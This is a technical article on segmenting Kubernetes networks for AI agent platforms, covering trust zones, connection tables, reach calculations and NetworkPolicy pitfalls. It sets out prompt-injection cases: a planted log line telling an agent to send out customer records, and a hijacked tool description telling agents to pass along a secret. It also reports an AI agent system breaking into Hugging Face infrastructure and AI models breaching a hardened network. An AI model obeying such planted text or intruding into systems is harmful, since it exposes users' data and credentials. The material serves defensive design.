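# Least-privilege network segmentation for AI agents, inference servers and control planes on Kubernetes

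## How a Kubernetes cluster is networked and what an agent platform runs on it

Kubernetes is an open-source system for running software in containers across a group of machines. A container packages a program with the files it needs and isolates it from other programs on the same machine, though they all share the machine's operating-system kernel. Organisations use Kubernetes for websites, databases and internal services, and increasingly for AI agents, programs that call a large language model in a loop and act on its replies by searching records, changing files or running code. By default, every program in a Kubernetes cluster can open a network connection to every other. Least-privilege network segmentation replaces this with a list of permitted connections, so that an attacker who takes over one program cannot freely contact the rest.

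### The parts of a cluster

A cluster consists of physical or virtual machines called nodes. Kubernetes places work on them in units called pods. A pod holds one or more containers that share a single network address. Network rules normally apply to pods rather than to individual containers or nodes.

The Kubernetes control plane decides what runs in the cluster. Its core, according to the Kubernetes component overview, is the API server, through which administrators and programs read and change the cluster's state. A database called etcd stores that state. A scheduler assigns each new pod to a node, and a controller manager runs the background processes that make the cluster match its declared configuration. On every node, a program called the kubelet starts the pods and keeps them running.

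Pods and most other objects belong to a namespace, a named group within the cluster. Kubernetes' *Namespaces* recommends using namespaces to divide a cluster among teams or projects. They prevent name clashes, and permissions and network rules can be applied to them, but by default a pod can connect to pods in other namespaces as easily as to those in its own.

Labels sort objects more finely. A label is a key with a value, such as `app: vllm`. Kubernetes' *Labels and Selectors* explains that many objects may carry the same label and that an administrator may change it at any time. Kubernetes uses labels to decide where traffic goes. A pod's address changes when the pod is replaced, so a client normally connects to a service, which is a stable name and address for whichever pods currently carry a given label. A service called `models` in the namespace `inference` has the name `models.inference.svc.cluster.local`,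 which the cluster's DNS server translates into an address.

A careless label can therefore send traffic to the wrong program. *Inside Job* (Bufalino, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2025) reports an example in Thanos, a set of components that extends the monitoring system Prometheus. Two of the components had the same label, so an attacker inside either could listen on the right port and receive requests meant for the other.

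Programs also need an identity to call the API server, and a service account provides it. Every pod has one; if nobody chooses an account, the pod gets the default account of its namespace. Kubernetes puts a token for that account in the pod, even if the program doesn't need it, unless the pod's specification turns this off. According to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*, clusters since version 1.22 issue short-lived tokens and renew them automatically. Red Hat's *Zero trust AI agents on Kubernetes* (2026) describes the tokens as long-lived by default, which applies only to older versions. Short-lived tokens limit how long a thief can use a copied token, but an intruder who stays in the pod can read the renewed one.

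### The flat network

Kubernetes gives each pod its own address, unique in the cluster. The network model in Kubernetes' *Services, Load Balancing, and Networking* requires that every pod can reach every other directly, on the same node or a different one, unless someone has deliberately segmented the network. Engineers call such a network flat. This design spares administrators from linking containers on different machines by hand, as they often had to in older container systems. It also lets them treat pods much like ordinary machines and move existing applications over with little change.

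By default, according to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, Kubernetes allows all inbound and outbound connections for any pod that no policy covers. If the nodes have a route to the internet, as they usually do, their pods generally have one too. Traffic between pods is also unencrypted by default.

In a cluster of 200 pods, this permits connections between 200 × 199 = 39,800 ordered pairs of calling and receiving pods. An agent platform of that size might need one or two dozen kinds of connection, and the pairs those don't cover are useful only to an intruder.

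Kubernetes relies on a separate component, the network plugin, to connect the pods. Common choices are Cilium, Calico and OVN-Kubernetes. The plugin also enforces NetworkPolicy, the standard object that lists allowed connections for selected pods. Some simpler plugins ignore these objects, but the API server still accepts and stores them, so an administrator can read back a sensible set of rules that blocks no traffic.

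### Lateral movement and least privilege

In lateral movement, an intruder uses a program they already control to reach and take over others. The first program does not have to be valuable, as long as it can contact something that is.

Bufalino and colleagues studied this in otherwise well-secured clusters. They assumed an attacker who controls one container and has ordinary access to the cluster network, but no administrator rights on the machine and no access to the Kubernetes API. In 287 open-source applications from six organisations, they found 634 network misconfigurations. The count includes faults that help an attacker only in combination with something else, such as a declared port on which no program listens. But some were serious on their own. Concourse, a system that builds and tests software, opened ports on its main server that led through tunnels to its worker machines. These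 ports should have been available only from within that server, but any pod on the flat network could use them. Through them, Bufalino and colleagues were able to start containers of their own choosing and edit running jobs.

An attacker can also move between workloads by escaping to the node or by stealing credentials. Because containers share their node's kernel, an attacker who exploits a kernel flaw may escape from a container to the node. Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy* warns that a skilled attacker could then use the kubelet's permissions to reach workloads on other nodes. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports a case involving stolen credentials. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the production infrastructure of the company, which hosts AI models and datasets, and reached internal datasets and several service credentials. According to the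 security vendor Elastic, the intruder used an untrusted dataset to gain control of one Kubernetes pod that processed such data, collected credentials there, and spread to several clusters.

Least privilege is the principle that each user or program should have only the access its job requires. Kubernetes applies it by default to API permissions but not to network connections. If role-based access control, the usual permission system, is on, a default service account can do almost nothing at the API server until an administrator grants it permissions. A new pod, however, can connect to everything until an administrator restricts it. Applying least privilege to the network means reversing that default, which in practice requires grouping the pods into zones and writing down which connections each zone needs.

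### What an agent platform adds

Agents fit Kubernetes somewhat awkwardly. A web server usually runs as many identical copies, any of which can answer a request. The announcement of the Agent Sandbox project (Kubernetes, 2026) describes an agent as typically a single long-lived workspace with its own state. Such an agent is idle for hours and then briefly busy, and it often needs somewhere to run code that nobody has checked. Agent Sandbox adds a Kubernetes object for these workspaces. It supports stronger isolation than an ordinary container through gVisor, which puts a second kernel in software between the program and the machine, or Kata Containers, which runs each pod in a small virtual machine. It can also keep spare pods ready, since starting a new one takes about a second.

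The project uses "sandbox" for a workspace that may hold the whole agent, but for network rules it is better to distinguish the agent runtime from the sandbox. The agent runtime is the program, written by the platform's developers, that calls the model, reads the reply and requests tool calls in a loop. The sandbox is the isolated, usually short-lived environment that runs code written by the model, which possibly nobody has read.

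An example cluster has six namespaces: `agents`, `sandboxes`, `gateway`, `tools`, `inference` and `platform`. The example also includes the API server and the world outside the cluster. Suppose a user asks an agent why last night's invoice export failed and how many errors occurred each hour.

1. The task reaches the agent runtime in `agents`. The runtime combines it with its standing instructions and a description of the tools on offer.

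2. The runtime sends this text to the gateway, a proxy that authenticates, checks and logs each call. The gateway passes it to the inference server, a program such as vLLM that holds the model's weights and computes the reply.

3. The reply contains a request to search the export logs. The model has not connected to anything: its output is text, and the runtime turns that text into a network call. The call goes through the gateway to a tool server in `tools`, probably over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to agents. The tool server logs in to the log store with its own credentials and returns the matching lines.

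4. The runtime adds those lines to the text and calls the model again. This time the reply contains a short script that counts errors by hour. The runtime asks for the script to be run, again through the gateway. A tool server obtains a sandbox by way of the API server, the script runs there, and the counts come back.

5. A third call to the model produces the answer, which the runtime returns to the user.

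Real platforms vary on these points. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes a reference architecture in which agents may contact an outside model provider directly, and the gateway holds risky calls until a person approves them. In the example above, the runtime needed to contact only the gateway and the DNS server over three model calls and two tool calls, although on a flat network it could have contacted every pod in the cluster.

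"Control plane" can mean two things on a cluster that runs AI agents. Red Hat describes its project Kagenti as a control plane for AI agents, meaning a service that deploys agents and gives them identities. Kagenti is separate from the Kubernetes control plane. It runs in pods, as the agents do, and has different network needs. In a test that Red Hat describes, Kagenti's namespace had to be able to reach the agents, while a pod in an unauthorised namespace had its connections cut. An instruction to "block agents from the control plane" could therefore refer to Kagenti or to the API server. It is clearer to call a product's own management service the agent platform's controller, and to reserve "Kubernetes control plane" for the API server, its database and the controllers behind it.

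### What an attacker would want

Each component in the example holds something different, and the differences decide how strictly to guard it.

| Component | What it holds | What control of it would give an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runtime | Users' conversations, saved memory, an identity that the gateway accepts | Any tool call that the agent may make |
| Sandbox | Files supplied for the task | A place inside the cluster to run code |
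| Gateway | Callers' tokens, the log of calls, often keys for outside model providers | The ability to approve, alter or hide calls |
| Tool servers | Credentials for databases, code repositories and cloud accounts | Direct access to customer data and business systems |
| Inference server | Model weights, the text of every request | Theft of the model, altered replies to every agent |
| Platform services | Stored secrets, logs and metrics | Other components' credentials, false answers to name lookups |
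| Kubernetes control plane | The recorded state of the whole cluster | Power to start, change or delete anything, including network policies |

The tool servers hold the credentials by design. Podala Narasimha argues that an agent which never sees a password cannot be tricked into revealing it, and this seems right, but storing the credentials in the tool servers makes them a more valuable target than the agents they protect. A well-built sandbox holds almost nothing worth stealing, but it is the component most likely to run hostile code, so nearly all of its danger comes from what it can contact.

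Inference servers may be dangerous even though they only take in text and return text. *Breached in 86 seconds* (Sharma and Sedai, 2026), by two security researchers at Microsoft, reconstructs an attack on Microsoft's managed Kubernetes service in which identity credentials left the cluster 86 seconds after a malicious software package arrived in an inference pod. Sharma and Sedai write that a single such pod can hold service account tokens, credentials for the systems that build and deploy software, and an identity with rights in the company's cloud account. This one incident doesn't show how common such pods are, but it does show that an intruder may take credentials before model weights.

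### Prompt injection

An attacker can redirect an agent without breaking into it, by planting instructions in text the agent reads. This is called prompt injection, and it works because a language model receives its instructions and data as one stream of text and does not reliably tell them apart. In the invoice example, someone able to write to the export logs could add a line telling any agent that reads it to send customer records to an outside address. The search tool would return the line, the runtime would pass it to the model, and the model's next reply might contain a request to send the records. If the agent saves the line in its memory, the effect can outlast the task. The attacker does not have to alter a program or steal a password. Reviewing an agent runtime's code therefore reveals less about what the agent will do than it would for ordinary software, because the code fixes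 how the loop runs, while the model and everything it has read determine which calls the loop makes. Podala Narasimha accordingly designs for an attacker who, after a successful injection, chooses all of the agent's tool calls and their arguments. The paper contains no measurements, so this is a cautious assumption and not an estimate of how often injection works. It is a sensible assumption for network design because a runtime that passed every review may still try to open a connection that nobody planned.

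## Dividing the cluster into trust zones and listing the allowed connections

Most organisations already separate teams in their clusters by namespace. On an agent platform, this puts the program an attacker can most easily redirect in the same namespace as the credentials they most want.

### Why a team's namespace is the wrong boundary

Suppose a billing team runs the invoice agent in a namespace called `billing`, together with a small model server and the tool server that holds the password for the invoice database. An administrator blocks traffic from other teams' namespaces but leaves traffic inside `billing` open because the team's components have to work together. An attacker then plants an instruction in the export logs, and the agent follows it. Although the namespace boundary still protects other teams, the attacker can now bypass the gateway and contact the tool server and model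 server on any port they have open, if the agent's runtime can fetch web addresses or run commands itself.

Sharing a namespace also exposes stored passwords, because anyone allowed to create pods in a namespace can attach any secret stored there to a new pod. If the database password is stored in the same namespace as the billing agents, a deployment tool with permission to start those agents could start one that has the password.

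Red Hat's trial of Kagenti shows when a shared team namespace is easiest to defend. Three agents (a coordinator, a worker and a critic) shared the namespace `beeai-team`, and the access rules let each call the other two. The published configuration gives addresses only for the worker and the critic, presumably for the coordinator to use, so two of the six allowed connections may have been enough. The extra access probably did little harm, because the sample agent had no tools and the three pods could be trusted about equally. Red Hat judged namespace isolation sufficient for a proof of concept, but it would no longer be sufficient if someone added a tool server with a database password to `beeai-team`.

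Team namespaces are still useful. Each has an owner who is responsible for its contents. Administrators can cap the processors, memory and GPUs that its pods request, and can give each team rights over only its own objects. When the teams are separate tenants, such as customers who must not see each other's data, the boundary between tenants matters at least as much as any boundary within one. A single `agents` namespace for all customers would put competitors' agents together. An agent platform with several tenants therefore needs to be divided by both owner and trust zone.

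### Sorting workloads by trust

A trust zone is a group of workloads that run equally trusted code on equally trusted input and would do similar harm if an attacker took them over. To place a workload, a designer can ask who controls its code, who controls its input, what credentials it holds, and how much harm its takeover would cause.

The sandbox and the agent runtime belong in separate zones because different parties control the code they run, even though the same team owns both and they work on the same task. For the same reason, a company's own tool servers should be separated from those it gets from outside. Podala Narasimha works through a case in which a third-party tool server, approved months earlier, changes its tool's description to tell agents to read a configuration secret and pass it along as a parameter. The company's staff changed nothing, so a review of their code would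 not have caught this. A third-party tool server therefore belongs in a different zone from the one that holds the customer database's password.

Input is harder to judge because untrusted text on an agent platform passes from one component to another. The runtime reads log lines, web pages and tickets that strangers can write. A tool server receives arguments that the model chose after reading that text, so its input is suspect too. The runtime and the tool server are much alike in code and input, but they differ in credentials, since only the tool server can log in to the database.

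In most of the remaining cases, the damage a takeover would cause determines the zone. An inference server used for experiments and one that answers every production agent may run identical software, but an attacker who controls the second can alter the replies that the whole platform acts on. A DNS server and a secret store are both infrastructure maintained by the same people, but a takeover of the secret store exposes everyone's passwords, while the DNS server holds mostly addresses.

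These questions can produce too many zones, because every tool server has slightly different credentials and a strict reader could give each its own zone. Each new zone adds connections to approve and maintain, so a split is worthwhile when it would block an important connection. Otherwise, narrower rules for individual pods inside the zone are enough.

### A threat model that concedes the agent

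Podala Narasimha's threat model, published in October 2026, covers agents that operate Kubernetes clusters: they read logs, propose fixes and sometimes apply them. It lists five sources of trouble:

- text that an attacker plants for the agent to read
- a malicious or hijacked tool server
- code that the agent writes under an attacker's influence
- a user who tries to exceed their own rights by way of the agent
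- plain error, with no attacker at all

Podala Narasimha assumes that the attacker controls the agent, so the design does not trust the model, the agent process, anything the agent reads, or generated code. It trusts the Kubernetes control plane, the nodes' kernel and container runtime, the gateway, the policy engines and the identity provider.

Agents, tool servers and sandboxes each have their own namespace, with a gateway between the agents and the tool servers. An agent can contact the DNS server, the gateway and one outside model endpoint, but has no route to the API server. Each tool server has its own service account with narrow rights. One server reads logs and metrics and removes secrets from them, another can only open pull requests, which people review, and a third requests sandboxes. The sandboxes have no permissions and no outgoing connections.

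Podala Narasimha's evaluation contains no measurements. It consists of four attacks worked through on paper and a table that matches ten threats to layers of defence, with ratings based on the author's own judgement. The paper therefore cannot show how often the design would stop a real attacker, but the case for separate namespaces doesn't depend much on such figures. If an attacker controls the agent, no component that the agent can contact directly may rely on the agent behaving well. The simplest remedy is to let the agent contact few components directly.

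The architecture divides the agent into a reader, which handles untrusted text with read-only tools, and a planner, which proposes actions and never sees the raw text. Its own reasoning suggests a network boundary between them, because their inputs deserve very different levels of trust. But both run in the agent namespace, and the sample network rule allows the same outgoing connections from every pod labelled as an agent. The architecture instead separates them by identity and by the tools the gateway lets each one use. Putting them in separate zones would add the network boundary and require one more namespace.

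Two of the paper's limits matter for a whole cluster. It doesn't cover hardening inference servers, because it treats the model provider as a service outside the cluster. It also treats the gateway as trusted, so it gives little detail on what an intruder who took over the gateway could contact.

### Combining zones with tenants

One way to divide a cluster by both owner and trust is to give each team separate namespaces for agents, sandboxes and tools, such as `billing-agents`, `billing-sandboxes` and `billing-tools`. Three teams that share one gateway, one inference and one platform namespace would need 3 × 3 + 3 = 12 namespaces. Administrators can still set quotas and access rights for each team, but they have to spread them over three namespaces. The billing team keeps its database password in `billing-tools`, so someone who is only allowed to start agents cannot attach it to a pod.

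The other way is to use two labels, such as `tenant: billing` and `zone: tools`, and write network rules that refer to them. If the labels are on pods, a team can keep its single namespace. But whoever creates a pod normally chooses its labels, so an intruder with that right could label a pod `zone: tools` and gain a tool server's network access, unless a separate check rejects the label. Labels on namespaces are safer, because Kubernetes' standard administrator role for a namespace does not permit changes to the namespace itself.

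The two approaches combine well if each zone of each tenant gets its own namespace, labelled with both the zone and the tenant. An administrator can then write a rule such as "agents may call the gateway" once for all tenants, and use a template to generate the rules that keep tenants apart. Pod labels alone are reasonable where one trusted pipeline creates every pod, or where a company can't reorganise its namespaces soon.

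Shared services weaken the separation between tenants, whichever method an organisation chooses. An intruder who controls a gateway serving three teams can use its connections to all three teams' tools. Gateways need few resources, so each tenant can usually have its own. Inference servers occupy expensive GPUs, so tenants will often have to share the servers.

### When to use separate clusters

The namespaces in a cluster share an API server, a network plugin and, unless administrators arrange otherwise, nodes. A serious flaw in any of these can remove every boundary between namespaces at once. Separate clusters are better when the organisation could not accept that outcome, typically when customers run their own code and have reason to attack one another, or when a law or contract requires separate administration.

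An agent with permission to change a cluster's workloads is safer outside that cluster, where it cannot alter the rules that restrict it. Podala Narasimha's system model allows the agent to run in a management cluster that administers other clusters.

Sandboxes are also good candidates for a separate cluster. If that cluster runs only sandboxes, code that escapes from one to its node can reach little there except other sandboxes. The tool servers then request sandboxes from a second API server.

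Using separate clusters adds another control plane to patch and monitor, and the clusters cannot easily share spare capacity. Network rules between clusters are also coarser. One cluster's policies cannot ordinarily select pods in another by label, so administrators use address ranges or a gateway instead. Each cluster also needs its own credentials, or an intruder may move from one to the next, as happened at Hugging Face. For a single company whose teams broadly trust each other, one cluster with well-kept zones, and perhaps a second for sandboxes, seems a sensible starting point.

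### The connection table

The example cluster has eight zones: the six namespaces, the API server and the outside world. Each zone could open connections to the seven others, which makes 8 × 7 = 56 ordered pairs, of which the platform needs 18.

| From | May open connections to | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Outside | gateway | Users submit tasks |
| Gateway | agents, inference, tools, outside, platform | Deliver tasks, pass on model and tool calls, use outside model providers, look up names, send logs |
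| Agents | gateway, platform | Call models and tools, look up names |
| Sandboxes | none | |
| Inference | platform | Look up names, fetch credentials |
| Tools | sandboxes, API server, platform | Send scripts and read results, request sandboxes, search logs and fetch credentials |
| Platform | API server, agents, gateway, inference, tools | Find out what is running, collect metrics |
| API server | platform | Consult checking services before it accepts an object |

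Each entry in the list runs from the program that opens the connection to the program that accepts it. Replies use the same connection, so the gateway can return a model's answer to an agent without another entry.

A developer might expect several of the 38 closed pairs to be open. Agents use tool servers and inference servers constantly, but they cannot contact either directly because every such call goes through the gateway. They also cannot contact the API server. Podala Narasimha lets agents call an outside model endpoint directly, but the example moves that connection to the gateway, so agents have no direct route out of the cluster. Inference servers have none either, so someone has to bring model weights into the cluster another way.

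Each entry in the table still needs a port and, where possible, specific pods. For example, the platform's monitoring pods need to reach an inference server's metrics port, but the platform's DNS server doesn't need to call the inference server at all. Operators also need to decide which connections to allow within each zone. Agents that talk to one another through the gateway don't need direct connections to each other, but inference servers that split one model across several machines do. If the DNS server forwards queries for names outside the cluster to an outside resolver, the table also needs a nineteenth entry, from platform to outside.

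Even when two zones are not allowed to connect directly, text may still pass between them by a permitted route. Podala Narasimha, drawing on the programmer Simon Willison and on a rule from Meta, argues that serious harm from an agent usually requires three things in one session: untrusted input, access to sensitive data or privileged actions, and a way to communicate outside or change something. The table divides these among zones, so that agents read the untrusted text, tool servers can open the database, and only the gateway can call outside. But the gateway connects the other zones on request, so an agent that may use both a database tool and an email tool can regain all three, depending on the gateway's rules for individual calls. A network policy does not filter individual calls.

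### Computing reach

An attacker who controls one zone can use its connections to take over another, then continue from there. The first zone's reach is the set of zones the attacker can contact this way. It consists of the zone itself, every zone in its row of the table, every zone in those zones' rows, and so on until no new zones appear.

From agents, the first step gives the gateway and the platform. In the second step the gateway adds inference, tools and the outside world, and the platform adds the API server, which makes six zones. In the third step the tool servers add the sandboxes, and the attacker can contact all seven. The same procedure gives these totals for every starting zone:

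| Starting zone | Zones in one step | Within two steps | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Gateway | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Agents | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Sandboxes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inference | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Tools | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Platform | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| API server | 1 | 5 | 7 |

On a flat network, an agent could contact all seven zones in one step. The table blocks two thirds of the zone pairs, but a sufficiently capable attacker who starts in any zone except sandboxes can still reach every zone within three steps. This is normal for a connected system, because an attacker can try to follow the same route that an outside task must take through the gateway and the tools to a sandbox.

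The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that an attacker will compromise every zone they can contact. Being able to contact the API server does not give an attacker control of it. A DNS server's account, for example, can usually read which services exist but not change anything. If an attacker does take control of the API server, counting further steps is pointless because they can delete the network policies.

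Reach understates risk in other ways. It does not account for escapes from a container to its node, stolen credentials that work from anywhere, or the content sent over allowed connections. A sandbox cannot open connections, but a tool server reads the script's output and the gateway passes it back to the agent. A hostile script could print a new instruction for the model, or output designed to crash the program that parses it. The sandbox's reach of zero therefore means that code inside it cannot choose what to contact. This is an important protection, but a tool server should still treat everything it reads from a sandbox as hostile.

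### Splitting the platform zone

The inference row shows a weakness in the table. An inference server may open connections only to the platform zone, but five zones are within two steps. The platform zone can receive connections from five zones and open connections to five because it combines services that other zones must call, especially DNS, with services that must call other zones, especially monitoring. An intruder who gets into the platform zone through a service like DNS can use the connections allowed for monitoring to reach other zones.

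Splitting the zone in two fixes this. Every namespace except `sandboxes` can still reach DNS, and DNS connects out only to the API server, where it gets the addresses of services. Monitoring, the log store and secret storage become an operations zone. Operations can still call agents, gateway, inference and tools to collect metrics, but agents can no longer call operations.

Closing that one connection puts operations two steps from the agents instead of one, since an attacker can still go through the gateway. Making it three steps also requires removing the gateway's connection to operations. The gateway doesn't need it, because monitoring calls the gateway to fetch its metrics, a collector on each node picks up its logs, and Kubernetes can supply its keys when the pod starts. The inference servers can work without a connection to operations in the same way. Only the tool servers, which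 search the logs and fetch credentials, and the API server, which calls the checking services, still open connections to operations. The shortest routes from agents to operations now take three steps, through either the gateway and a tool server or DNS and the API server.

The platform now has nine zones and needs connections for 21 of the 72 ordered pairs of zones. The list is slightly longer than before, but the change protects the inference zone most. An attacker starting there could previously reach five zones within two steps and seven within three. Now the attacker can reach only DNS and the API server within two steps. Operations is the only other zone within three steps, and the attacker would have to take over the API server to reach it.

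### What an extra step costs an attacker

If operations are one step away from an agent, an attacker who controls the agent can reach them without taking over another zone. Moving them to three steps away means the attacker must first take over two more zones. How much protection this adds depends on how hard a takeover is, and AI systems that can break into networks on their own have made takeovers easier.

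The clearest recent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports how three OpenAI models performed against a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network had separately administered parts for corporate, management and research systems, along with single sign-on, a dedicated administrator workstation, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on the machines. Each model started on a machine with network access but no login for the company's systems, and had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the research network's chief administrator account.

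Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. An unrelated fault cut a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

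The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. No person or AI system watched the network or responded to the intrusion. Some Windows protections for stored credentials were off because they didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the most recent patches. The network was also small and ran Windows on the company's own premises, so the figures are only a rough guide for Kubernetes.

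A mistake in the router's configuration let the models forge connections that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could contact protected internal services immediately, without first taking over the outward-facing machines. AISI described this as an unintended start from "assumed compromise", which is roughly the position of an attacker in an agent's pod. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a correctly configured network boundary holds against these models. It does show that they needed few resources to get through the defences behind a failed boundary, and that a single configuration error can let an attacker skip steps that the designer had counted on.

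AISI's figures give only a rough idea of the cost per step. The whole route from the starting machine to the administrator's password hash cost $168, so if it involved at least two takeovers, they cost at most $84 each on average. A database of customer records is worth far more than that to a thief, so the cost of two additional takeovers wouldn't deter an attacker of this ability.

The extra steps may still make the attacker visible. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders have a 30% chance of noticing and stopping each takeover, independently of the others. An attacker who needed no takeovers before the split and now needs two gets through unnoticed with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The true detection rate varies enormously between organisations. If nobody is watching, it is zero, and the two takeovers only delay the attacker by some hours. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised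 Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes tests in which staff of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency played the attacker at two organisations. They gained control of the central Windows domain at both, and only one organisation's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted by Help Net Security, also cautioned against reading the AISI result as proof that a model could evade a capable security team.

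Extra steps in an attacker's path also add less protection if the zones along it share a weakness. If a gateway and a tool server use the same vulnerable library, one exploit may work on both, and the second takeover would then require almost no extra effort.

For the example cluster, this favours removing connections over lengthening routes. The sandboxes' reach of zero protects better than any distance of three, because even an attacker with unlimited patience has no connection to use without breaking the sandbox itself. Where a route has to exist, the connection table helps defenders watch it. On a flat network, a connection from an agent to the secret store might be routine. Once administrators have listed every approved pair, an attempted connection between any other pair means either a mistake in the list or an intruder, and someone should investigate it promptly.

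## How Kubernetes decides whether a connection is allowed

An administrator enforces a connection table by translating it into NetworkPolicy objects, each of which selects pods by label within one namespace. A NetworkPolicy can contain only allow rules, but selecting a pod blocks any of its connections that no rule allows.

### The rule for a single connection

Suppose pod *a* tries to connect to pod *b* on port *p*. The network plugin makes an egress check on *a* and an ingress check on *b*, and the connection opens only if both succeed:

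allowed(*a*, *b*, *p*) = egress(*a* → *b*, *p*) AND ingress(*a* → *b*, *p*)

The egress check depends on the policies that select *a* for egress:

- If no policy does, the check succeeds for every destination and port.
- If at least one policy does, the check succeeds only if some rule in one of those policies matches both *b* and *p*.

The ingress check works the same way, using the policies that select *b* for ingress. The directions are independent, so a policy that restricts inbound connections to an agent does not limit the agent's outbound connections.

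As in the connection table, replies to an allowed connection need no separate rule. If no policy lets the gateway contact agents, the gateway can still reply to an agent's request but can't open a new connection to the agent.

When several policies select the same pod, their rules add up, regardless of the order in which they were created. Suppose one policy lets every pod call the inference servers on port 8000, and a colleague later adds another that lets only the gateway do so. Every pod can still call them because the old rule still matches. The colleague has to find the old policy and edit or delete it. Red Hat warns in an article on common network policy mistakes that this makes large clusters hard to debug, because explaining an unexpected connection requires reading every policy that selects the pod.

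Adding a rule to a pod that policies already restrict cannot break a working connection, so teams can maintain their policies in separate files. The first policy to select a pod for ingress or egress can break connections, because the pod goes from allowing all traffic in that direction to allowing only what the policy lists.

### Default deny, and one approved connection

A default-deny policy selects every pod in a namespace and allows nothing. This one closes the `agents` namespace of the example cluster in both directions:

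```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: closed
  namespace: agents
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: [Ingress, Egress]
```

The empty `podSelector` matches every pod in the namespace, including pods created later. Red Hat demonstrated the need for a default-deny policy with a namespace called `qtodo`, which had an ingress policy for its database but no default deny. The ingress policy protected the database from a rogue pod in the namespace, but the pod could reach every other target in the demonstration, including the internet, a secret store in another namespace and the central server of a security product.

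To open the connection from agents to the gateway, the administrator writes an egress rule in `agents`:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: runtime-to-gateway
  namespace: agents
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels: {app: agent-runtime}
  policyTypes: [Egress]
  egress:
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: gateway}
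      podSelector:
        matchLabels: {app: gateway}
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 8443}
```

and a matching ingress rule in `gateway`:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: gateway-from-runtime
  namespace: gateway
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels: {app: gateway}
  policyTypes: [Ingress]
  ingress:
  - from:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: agents}
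      podSelector:
        matchLabels: {app: agent-runtime}
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 8443}
```

NetworkPolicy has no field for a namespace's name, so these rules use `kubernetes.io/metadata.name`, a label that Kubernetes puts on every namespace and that nobody can change.

The next table adds the policies one at a time and also includes a default deny for `gateway`. In this example, `sandboxes` has no policies yet.

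| Policies in place | Can an agent runtime call the gateway? | Can a sandbox call the gateway? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Default deny in `agents` | No | Yes |
| And the egress rule in `agents` | Yes | Yes |
| And default deny in `gateway` | No | No |
| And the ingress rule in `gateway` | Yes | No |

An administrator who tests only the approved connection might stop at the third row, where that connection works. The gateway would then still accept calls from every pod with unrestricted egress.

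The runtime can't find the gateway by name yet, because default deny also blocks DNS lookups. It needs another egress rule for the DNS server's pods, usually on port 53 over both UDP and TCP. The rule should use the port the pods listen on, which may differ from the port of the service in front of them. On OpenShift, Red Hat's Kubernetes distribution, the DNS pods listen on 5353, and Red Hat found that a rule for port 53 there permits no lookups.

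The revised design has nine zones and 21 approved connections, and it needs at least 36 entries of this kind. Fifteen of the connections are between pods and need two entries each, one for the pods at each end. The other six have the API server or the outside world at one end, so administrators can write an entry only for the pods at the other end.

### Selector errors

In the ingress rule above, `namespaceSelector` and `podSelector` belong to a single list item, so a caller must satisfy both. With one more hyphen they become two items:

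```yaml
  - from:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: agents}
    - podSelector:
        matchLabels: {app: agent-runtime}
```

A caller now has to satisfy only one of the two conditions. The rule admits every pod in `agents`, whatever its label, and also any pod labelled `app: agent-runtime` in the policy's own namespace, `gateway`. The intended connection still works, so an ordinary test would not reveal the mistake.

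How much access the extra hyphen allows depends on the selectors. For example, an administrator who wants to admit monitoring pods from any namespace might combine an empty `namespaceSelector`, which matches all namespaces, with a `podSelector` for the monitoring label. If a hyphen splits the selectors into two items, the rule admits every pod in the cluster. The API server accepts both forms because both are valid. The Kubernetes documentation recommends running `kubectl describe` on the policy to see how Kubernetes has interpreted the rules.

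Empty values cause similar problems. `ingress: []` is an empty list of rules and allows no incoming connections, while `ingress: [{}]` contains one rule with no conditions and allows all of them. If a policy with `ingress: [{}]` applies to every pod in a namespace, no other NetworkPolicy can block incoming connections to those pods.

If a policy omits `policyTypes`, Kubernetes always applies it to ingress, but applies it to egress only if it contains egress rules. A policy with no rules and no `policyTypes`, meant to block all outgoing traffic, therefore blocks incoming traffic instead and leaves outgoing traffic open.

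### From labels to packet filters

Packets carry addresses and port numbers but no labels, so the network plugin has to translate. For the connection from agents to the gateway, a typical plugin works roughly as follows:

1. It watches the API server for changes to policies, namespaces and pods.
2. It finds the pods that each selector currently matches and looks up their addresses. If the gateway runs as two pods, at 10.0.3.17 and 10.0.5.9, the egress rule becomes "TCP to either of these addresses on port 8443".
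3. On every node that runs an agent runtime, it installs a filter for the runtime's outgoing packets. On the gateway's nodes it installs a filter for incoming packets.
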